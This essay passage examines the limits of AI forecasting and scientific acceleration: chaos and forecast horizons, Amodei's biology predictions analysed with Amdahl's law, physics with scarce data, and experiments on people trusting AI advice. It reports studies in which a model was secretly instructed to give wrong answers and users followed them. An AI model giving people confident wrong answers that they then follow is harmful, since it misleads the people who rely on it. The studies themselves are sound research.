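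Close elections are hard to predict even at the last moment. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares day-before forecasts from superforecasters and a large prediction market for 16 American races. The superforecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance of winning, and the market gave him 43%. He won, so the superforecasters had favored the right candidate, but only barely.

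The index doesn't show how much better anyone could do. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and concludes that we can only rank forecasters against one another. Nobody knows whether a forecaster who made perfect use of today's information would score 72 or 95 on ForecastBench's questions.

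People who consult an oracle also usually want more than a probability. Croesus wanted to know what would happen if he attacked Persia, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls a conditional forecast. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, though they didn't yet have a good measure.

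Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell you what to do. A recession is perhaps more likely if the opposition wins the next election, but that could be because a weak economy makes voters turn to the opposition. To advise a voter, a forecaster would have to estimate how the election result itself would affect the economy. Such estimates are hard to test because we can't rerun an election with a different winner. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

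Both human and AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. On Metaculus's scale, someone who had said 50% would have beaten them by 230 points on that question. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so one miss proves little, and some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt there is a special problem with forecasting AI. However, he says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck.

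### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A far more intelligent system would presumably close some of the gap between 68.9 and 100. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the extreme case, a mind that could calculate the whole future because it knew the position of everything and every force acting on it. Some writers on AI argue from chaos theory that a superintelligence would still fall far short of this. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in what you know about the present grow exponentially, so they soon ruin a prediction even if your theory is perfect.

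Suppose, for example, that you know where the ball is in a pinball machine, apart from a tiny error to one side. When the ball hits a round pin, it strikes a slightly different point from the one you expected and leaves at a slightly different angle. The further it then travels, the further it strays from the path you predicted. If it travels about twice the sum of the ball's and pin's radii before the next collision, the error grows roughly fivefold.

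Twelve bounces at this rate multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom grows to about two and a half centimetres, roughly the width of the ball. By then you can't tell which pin the ball will hit or whether it will miss them all. Measuring its starting position a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about four more bounces. Quantum physics also limits how precisely anyone can measure the ball, so no instrument could extend the prediction indefinitely.

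The forecast horizon is the time until the error becomes too large to tolerate. If errors grow exponentially at a rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), it is roughly:

*horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error)*

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Their growth rate, λ, is then ln 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day. If you can tolerate an error 32 times the initial one, the errors can double five times, so the forecast is useful for 10 days. Measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely adds ln 1,000 divided by 0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision, each extra day requires a larger absolute increase in precision than the last.

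Intelligence alone wouldn't provide even this, because λ, the rate at which errors grow, is a property of the atmosphere, and the initial error depends largely on thermometers, satellites and other instruments. A cleverer forecaster can correct the theory and use each measurement better, but somebody still has to take the measurements. Biologists likewise depend on experiments that nobody has run yet.

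For decades, the useful range of weather forecasts grew by about a day every ten years, even though the computers used to make them became exponentially faster. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations have tended to do worse than predicting the average weather for that place and time of year.

AI models now lead in weather forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular operation in February 2025, after it beat the centre's physics-based model by up to 20% on many measures. Such models learn from decades of past weather and need far less computing than physics-based models to produce a forecast. They have improved forecasts within the usual time range much more than they have extended that range.

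Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. The formula overestimates how far ahead weather can be predicted because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. Small errors in the atmosphere grow much faster than large ones. An error about a single thundercloud, for example, can double within hours. A thousandfold improvement in measurement would therefore probably extend forecasts by much less than 20 days.

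In many chaotic systems the averages are predictable even if the details aren't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In other chaotic systems, though, the averages themselves shift unpredictably.

It is also unclear how much chaos limits forecasts about people. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, but scientists don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances enough to change decisions. Iowa's Senate race was uncertain the day before the vote mainly because nobody had asked every voter, and a system with much better data might have predicted the result confidently. Some of the gap between 68.9 and 100 comes from missing data like this. Chaos may make part of the remaining gap permanent, but the argument doesn't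 establish how large that part is.

### Steering instead of predicting

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that intelligent agents don't need to predict everything they want to control. Neither an expert pinball player nor a beginner can predict where the ball will be after twelve bounces. But the expert uses the flippers to keep the ball in parts of the machine where there will be another chance to hit it, and out of the parts where it bounces wildly.

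A player who can see the ball to within a millimetre only needs to predict the next bounce or two. After one bounce the prediction is off by about five millimetres, which is still accurate enough to act on, and then the player looks again. Each look brings the error back to within a millimetre, so it doesn't build up.

Nobody knows in spring whether a storm will come on a given day in autumn, so people build roofs that will survive one whenever it comes. On this view, people should ask a superintelligence for a plan that works however unpredictable events turn out, rather than ask it to predict them.

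Some people argue that chaos helps whoever is steering, because a tiny push at the right moment can move the system a long way. To choose that push, you must know the state of the system precisely enough to predict what the push will do. You must also keep measuring and correcting, since a chaotic system soon drifts from the plan if you stop. Other agents may push back too, and if they react faster than you do, they could cancel your efforts even if they are less intelligent.

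Even if this reply is right, a superintelligence would not be omniscient. It would not know next month's weather or the twelfth bounce, and nobody should believe it if it claimed to. The reply's claim about power seems largely correct. An AI that could do the work of trillions of exceptionally able people would have enormous influence even if it forecast the weather no better than today's models.

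The two sides are therefore mostly answering different questions. Chaos is a good argument against an all-knowing oracle, but it gives little reason to think that advanced AI would be weak or harmless. A system that gets results by steering events is also an agent, even if it can only give advice, and some of its predictions may come true partly because people act on them.

A person who follows a plan with regular corrections doesn't have to trust the adviser as much, because they can compare each step with what happens and stop if the advice keeps failing. This only protects them if the early mistakes are small enough to survive.

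## Amodei's forecast for biology: what intelligence cannot supply alone

Medical researchers also work by trial and error, but they may wait years for a result. Anthropic's Dario Amodei discusses this problem at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay about the good that AI could do. He predicts enormous progress in biology but also lists what would hold back a system much smarter than any human.

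### The forecast

Amodei expects "powerful AI" to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the 5 to 10 years after such AI exists. He uses the term for a model that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can run as millions of copies. It can also spend weeks on a task by itself, order materials and control laboratory equipment. It isn't an oracle in the sense that AI researchers use, because it does much more than answer questions.

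Amodei imagines AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring living things. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them, because a program that analyses data can't make up for bad data. He thinks they are wrong to imagine AI only as a tool for analysing data.

Amodei guesses that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are techniques, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, and CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. If AI raised the rate to ten a year, discoveries that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years would take 5 to 10.

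Amodei has several reasons to think a shortage of intelligence holds these discoveries back. The same few researchers often make more than one of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small projects that few people thought promising, so money probably wasn't the main obstacle. Some could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

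Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. A biologist in 1990 had many clues besides CRISPR, and most of them led nowhere. Discoveries also take time to reach patients. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used to edit genes, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

Amodei's predictions include preventing Alzheimer's disease, doubling the human lifespan to 150 years, and perhaps cutting both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of progress at the recent rate to reach 95%. He says his list doesn't come from any rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

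### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can achieve.

The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and researchers often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. He notes that even if AI doubled the human lifespan within ten years, people might not know it yet. If an AI claimed that a treatment would let people live to 150, nobody could confirm this directly for decades.

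The second is the need for data. Biologists have huge amounts, but little of it isolates one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. Amodei once collected protein data that often didn't show which type of cell a protein came from, or which part of the cell.

The third factor is intrinsic complexity. This includes chaotic systems, and also systems like human metabolism, where so many reactions affect one another that it is hard to change one without disturbing the rest.

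The fourth is constraints from humans, such as laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks some of these rules cause needless delay, but says a well-behaved AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get around them.

The last is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a piece of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

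Of the five factors, Amodei treats only physical law as absolute. Intelligence can loosen the others over time, for instance by developing a cell test to replace a slow animal experiment. He therefore expects them to hold AI back severely at first, and less as it finds ways around them.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its "marginal return". An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help if it has run out of planes. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

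Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a year, but its researchers think of only 50 worth doing. Doubling the number of good ideas doubles the number of experiments. Doubling the ideas again, to 200, adds no experiments because the laboratory is at capacity, but the researchers can now choose the best 100. If this raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, they get eight successes a year instead of five. After that, more intelligence helps only if it improves the choice further, gets more out of each experiment or finds a way to run more of them.

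On these grounds Amodei rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He also thinks that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will speed up other sciences less than people imagine, because experiments will still take time.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-year drug programme

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole process when you accelerate only part of it:

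*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Programmers use the law to decide which part of a program is worth speeding up, but it applies to any series of steps that must happen one after another.

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years and thinking accounts for 30% of that time. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the programme takes 7.3 years. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the programme still takes seven years, which is less than four months shorter and an overall speed-up of 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times.

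A tenfold speed-up would mean finishing in one year, so 90% of the time has to go. Thinking provides only 30%, and the rest has to come from testing. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, a new drug typically spends seven years in human trials. The table divides those seven years in a plausible way and shortens each kind of trial by the same proportion:

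| Step | Today | Instant thinking | Tenfold speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking and design | 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| Small safety trials | 1 year | 1 year | 1.7 months |
| Trials to find a dose and look for an effect | 2 years | 2 years | 3.4 months |
| Large trials | 4 years | 4 years | 6.9 months |
| Total | 10 years | 7 years | 1 year |

The large trials are the hardest to shorten. A seven-month trial can't directly show that a drug keeps cancer from returning for three years. Researchers would need an early measurement, such as the level of a substance in the blood, that reliably predicts whether the cancer will return.

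### Faster trials and parallel trials

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether such a drug is worth taking.

A common rule of thumb supports him. To have a good chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of its two groups, where d is the difference the drug makes divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. If an AI designed much more effective drugs, their trials would therefore need far fewer patients.

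Smaller trials are quicker to fill, but researchers still have to follow each patient long enough to see the benefit. Smaller trials may also miss dangers. If none of 25 patients on a drug has a particular side effect, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 11%.

Amodei's best example of speed is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, so seven years isn't a fixed minimum. But many people were catching COVID at the time, so a difference between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups appeared within months. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, and a trial of a drug to prevent it would normally have to wait for people to fall ill.

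He also expects researchers to run many programmes at once. Amdahl's law limits how fast one programme can finish, but a hundred programmes that each take seven years could produce a hundred drugs in the seventh year, if there are enough patients, laboratories and money. This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

Much therefore depends on how many times researchers need to learn from one round of trials before starting the next. If a round takes seven years, only one fits in a decade, and nearly every drug has to work the first time. Amodei thinks a very good drug could get through trials in about a year, which would leave time for several rounds. He expects "a few tries" to be enough.

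### Mukunda on feedback

Mukunda (2026) argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that intelligence is only as powerful as the feedback it gets. He says AI has transformed programming, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plenty of data, quick feedback and clear right answers, so small errors are corrected before they build up. Curing cancer requires experiments on living things that may take years to respond. Greater intelligence might make more of these experiments succeed, but researchers would still have to wait for the results.

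His first historical case is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists worked on the design, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of nearly $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists but that scientists alone could not have produced it.

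The 4% figure for Los Alamos shows that brilliant people needed vast factories, but it doesn't measure how much their thinking contributed. It excludes the work of scientists elsewhere who had to figure out how to make the uranium and plutonium. It also measures cost, whereas Amdahl's law depends on how long each step takes, and a step that costs little can still delay the whole project.

Mukunda also thinks new knowledge gets harder to find as people learn more. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had easily done first-rate work during the quantum revolution, but that by then even first-rate physicists struggled to do second-rate work.

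The chip figure supports Mukunda's claim about diminishing returns, since each researcher now contributes about an eighteenth as much to a doubling. But chips kept improving because the industry employed far more researchers. Millions of AI researchers would be a much larger increase of the same kind, and might offset the diminishing returns for a long time, until something else, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory, became the main obstacle.

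Mukunda and Amodei mostly agree about the theory. Mukunda points out that Amodei asks the right question in his essay, namely what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. But he thinks the answer should make people more sceptical of Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

### Better experiments as a product of intelligence

Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter doubted that anyone could confidently rule out speeding up or avoiding most of his bottlenecks, because AI would devote more intellectual work to them than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. Another thought that using humanlike robots instead of people could by itself make experiments at least ten times faster. Others objected that he seems to imagine AI only slightly smarter than the best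 humans, and gives no reason why it should stop there.

One of Mukunda's own examples supports their case. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda tells the story to show the value of feedback, but the Wrights got that feedback because they were clever enough to test small wings before risking a whole aeroplane. The techniques on Amodei's list, such as better microscopes and cheaper genome sequencing, also made it easier to learn from experiments.

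Biologists might do something similar with a computer simulation of the human body, or with human tissue grown in a laboratory, but they would first have to check its predictions about patients. Records of past trials would help, and an AI could make much better use of them than people have. For a completely new kind of drug, the records might not contain anything similar, so someone would still have to give it to patients and wait for the results. After several predictions had proved correct, regulators could reasonably start to accept the simulation's predictions for similar drugs and ask for shorter trials.

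This seems the most plausible way for medicine to speed up dramatically, but the first steps have to go at the old speed. The commenters are right that nobody can rule out a way around each bottleneck, but that isn't evidence that AI will find one within ten years. Robots that work ten times faster don't make a tumour grow or shrink any faster.

### From 2024 to the share sale

Amodei has repeated his forecast several times. ifeng's *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026) describes a CBS *60 Minutes* interview in which he said that AI, working with leading scientists, might make medical progress ten times faster. In January 2026 he used the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay mainly about risks, and wrote that such AI could be one or two years away, but might be considerably further off.

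On 23 September 2026, Amodei said that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years sounded hard but was possible, provided AI could be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development (Sina, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”*, 2026). Amdahl's law makes this condition essential, because the stages include trials, which would limit the overall speedup if AI did not shorten them too. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) connects the remark with Claude's discovery of a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. If it proves useful, it will be the kind of discovery Amodei's forecast relies on, though the forecast requires about ten a year.

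Amodei made his boldest forecast in a video for investors in November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, who called it impossible.

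The video leaves out much of the caution in the 2024 essay. Amodei wrote that some rare cancers might well persist and that reversing the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's might be very difficult. He also counted his timeline from the arrival of powerful AI, whereas investors would naturally count from the day they watched the video. The letter to investors from Anthropic's founders is more careful. According to Constantin, it says that AI could bring cures "within reach" and "potentially" cure these diseases.

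MIT Technology Review also considers the ten-year promise impossible, because an algorithm can't skip seven years of human testing. This goes a little too far, since seven years is typical rather than a minimum, and even a drug that takes that long to test could be ready by late 2036 if its trials began by late 2029. For all four diseases to be things of the past by then, researchers would have to find the right drugs in about three years, nearly all of those drugs would have to work on the first attempt, and companies would have to make enough for everyone who needs them. Amodei's promise depends on much shorter trials, which would relax these conditions.

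### AI in drug companies so far

Isomorphic Labs, a company that grew out of Google's AI research, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not yet begun human trials, Newsroom America reports. This shows that a company with excellent AI and a great deal of money can still be several years from a finished drug, though it is little evidence of whether AI-designed drugs work.

Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, says the company already uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. Pfizer hopes to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Boshoff thinks AI is helping gradually and that the problem "isn't solved in a day". If Pfizer reaches its goal, patients will get more new drugs even if no trial becomes shorter.

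The largest reported gains are in paperwork. Anthropic's founders say their technology can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reports a similar gain in document review. If document review took six months of a ten-year programme, an 89% cut would save a little over five months, making the programme about 5% faster. Anthropic has also joined real drug programmes, which it considers the best way to find the bottlenecks.

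So far, AI has sped up writing and design while trials take about as long as before, much as Amdahl's law would suggest. This isn't strong evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the most capable models are only months old and no drug they helped design could have completed seven years of testing.

### Physics, where theories outnumber the data

Theoretical physics shows what happens when AI makes reasoning abundant but experiments stay scarce. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of them. The researchers then gave it the human solutions to the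 rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Its responses identified errors in the human solutions instead, and were correct in every case but one. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer.

Older tests also underrated the models because some of their questions and answers were faulty. When physicists at Yale re-graded several leading benchmarks, they found that the models' performance was nearly perfect (Sous, 2026, *Is Physics Dead?*). But Sous thinks the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculation matters. Robert Laughlin won a Nobel Prize for explaining a strange effect in electrons that no computer could have calculated directly. He guessed a formula with the right general properties, and it was correct.

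In all these tests physicists could work out the answer and settle a dispute by checking the calculation. They can't settle which theory describes nature in this way. The odds between two theories, A and B, change with new data according to Bayes' rule:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)*

If both theories predict all existing measurements equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however intelligent the person or machine calculating them. Amodei accepts this. He says that today's particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

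Intelligence can still produce some progress without new data. A physicist or an AI might show that a theory contradicts itself, or find a prediction that old measurements can test. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit astronomers had known about for decades. Nobody knows how many open questions a smarter person or AI could settle with existing data.

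Smidt (2026) points out in *Physics Is Different* that the branches of physics differ in scale, equipment and standards of evidence, so AI fits into some much better than others. By Mukunda's reasoning, AI should help most where experiments are quick and cheap, and least in fields like quantum gravity, the attempt to unite gravity with quantum physics. An experiment to detect quantum effects in gravity would need machines far beyond current technology, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). According to the same article, AI has not yet led any major discovery in physics.

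Paper submissions in theoretical high-energy physics grew by about 30% in a year, after never growing by more than 8% a year in the previous two decades. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that one researcher has already used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity. Neither an experiment nor a proof checker can test whether the proposal is true. The model's 49 correct answers are a good reason to trust its calculations in such a proposal, but not to believe that the proposal describes nature correctly, because none of the 50 problems required the model to choose between theories that fit the data equally well.

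## Experiments on people who consult an AI that may be wrong

A physicist can check how often a model gets calculations right before relying on it, but most people who ask a chatbot a question have never seen how often it gets that kind of question right, so they trust it for other reasons. Several research teams have measured how much people trust an AI by giving volunteers one whose answers the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

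### Film questions that an AI gets wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that few web pages describe, because language models tend to guess when they lack the information. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

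In Study 1a, people without the AI abstained on 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it abstained on 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers ran the experiment again with stored wrong answers instead of live ones. Abstention fell from 44% to 3% in the repeat.

In Study 2, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut correct answers from 28% to 10%. Average confidence roughly matched accuracy among people without the AI but far exceeded it among those with access.

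Some of the people who used the AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, because they got far fewer questions right than the others. If they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have got at least as many right.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Under this rule, as in the AA-Omniscience test, guessing is better than abstaining only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3 a reminder of the rule appeared with every question, and in Study 4 the AI's advice appeared automatically too, as it does in many search engines.

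| | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with the AI more accurate in all three studies, partly because they asked it less often in Studies 2 and 3. Over six questions, they asked it 4.93 times instead of 5.44 in Study 2, and 4.53 times instead of 5.27 in Study 3. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid the advice, so they must have overruled it more often. Payment also raised abstention a little among people with the AI in Studies 3 and 4, but it stayed far below the level of people without the AI. Based on the figures in the table, paid participants lost an average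 of about 6 cents a question with the AI and about 1 cent without it, while answering "I don't know" to all six questions would have cost them nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Nobody had told them the AI was bad at such questions, and anyone who had got good answers from chatbots before would have had some reason to trust this one. In Jäger's terms, the AI was a false authority, and people took it for a real one because nothing in its answers showed otherwise. The experiments don't show whether people would give up abstaining so completely if the AI were usually right, in which case giving it up would do less harm.

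Newer models also do better on the same questions. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which all got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone who copied one of these models would probably have beaten the unaided participants. The results therefore measure how people respond to wrong advice, but are little help in estimating how often they will receive it.

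### Puzzles with right and wrong advice

An AI that is sometimes right makes for a fairer test. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who worked on puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

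In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the AI solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

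Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time.

This figure probably overstates surrender. The AI's wrong answers were the same ones that tempt people working alone, who got more than half of the puzzles wrong. So some participants who seemed to follow the AI would have given that answer anyway, and others may have checked its explanation and made the same mistake. But this can't explain the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, because that compares people with the AI to people without it.

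In the third experiment, people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told at once whether they were right. With this pay and feedback, people who consulted the AI rejected 42% of its wrong answers, up from 20%. They still solved just 45.5% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, while people with the same pay and feedback solved a puzzle set aside for them to do without AI 64.2% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were better at resisting them.

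The same data also support consulting the AI. It was right about half the time, and people with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those without. If people had behaved the same way whatever the AI's error rate, access would have raised their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would have scored about 69%. That is much better than 46% but far below 95%, mainly because they would not have consulted the AI on nearly half of the puzzles, and people miss more correct answers by not consulting a more reliable AI.

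### Medical advice that people did not use

People can also fail to benefit from an AI that can give the right answer. Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of someone falling ill at home, drawn from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

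Given the full scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that these users had. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2%, about as often as the control group.

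Much of the useful information was lost in conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message described only some of the symptoms. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. People then had to choose from an average of about two suggestions, only 34% of which were relevant, and they did little better than chance. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Two others described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

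Participants would have scored better by deferring more to the model. The scoring didn't penalise extra conditions, so someone who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have named a relevant one about two thirds of the time, roughly twice as often as participants actually did. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but that people "struggle to get useful advice from it". Under Jäger's definition, an authority must be able to help the person who consults it, so these models weren't medical authorities for most people in the experiment.

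All three models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that six newer models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8% of a different set of written cases. But those models received the cases directly, and the gap that Bean and colleagues found appeared only when people were involved. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with an AI that played the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A newer model that asks better questions might close much of the gap, but only an experiment with real users could confirm it.

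In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI whose advice was always appropriate. They got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts followed the advice less and less as the series went on, which the researchers attribute to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with their own.

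Wolczynski and colleagues told some participants that the AI would advise selectively, then had it abstain on some decisions at random. Self-described experts followed more of the advice they did get, while people who thought they knew little about finance tended to follow less. Because the abstentions carried no information about how hard a decision was, the difference came from how people reacted to an adviser that sometimes gives no advice. An AI that abstained when it was likely to be wrong would be more useful, but it might still put off some of the novices who need it most.

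### Why an AI seems to know better

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Many chatbots show users some of this text, a summary of it, or just a label such as "analysing". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that these displays lead people to defer to AI for poor reasons.

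Lack and colleagues point out that people don't defer to something just because it appears to think. All adults can think, yet you wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. They argue that steps such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" make an AI look able to do your thinking for you, but you let it do so only if you also believe it thinks better than you do. Much of that belief comes from outside the conversation, such as from headlines about AI beating doctors. They cite a review that found very few of the studies behind such headlines were designed in a way that could support the claim. People may also see an AI do one narrow task well and assume it is good at related ones, as Narayan's students did with their professor.

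Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for part of this effect, seeing a human-like mind in fluent text. Pareidolia is psychologists' word for seeing things like faces in clouds. People may still have the impression of a mind when they know a computer wrote the text, just as they still see the face when they know it is a cloud.

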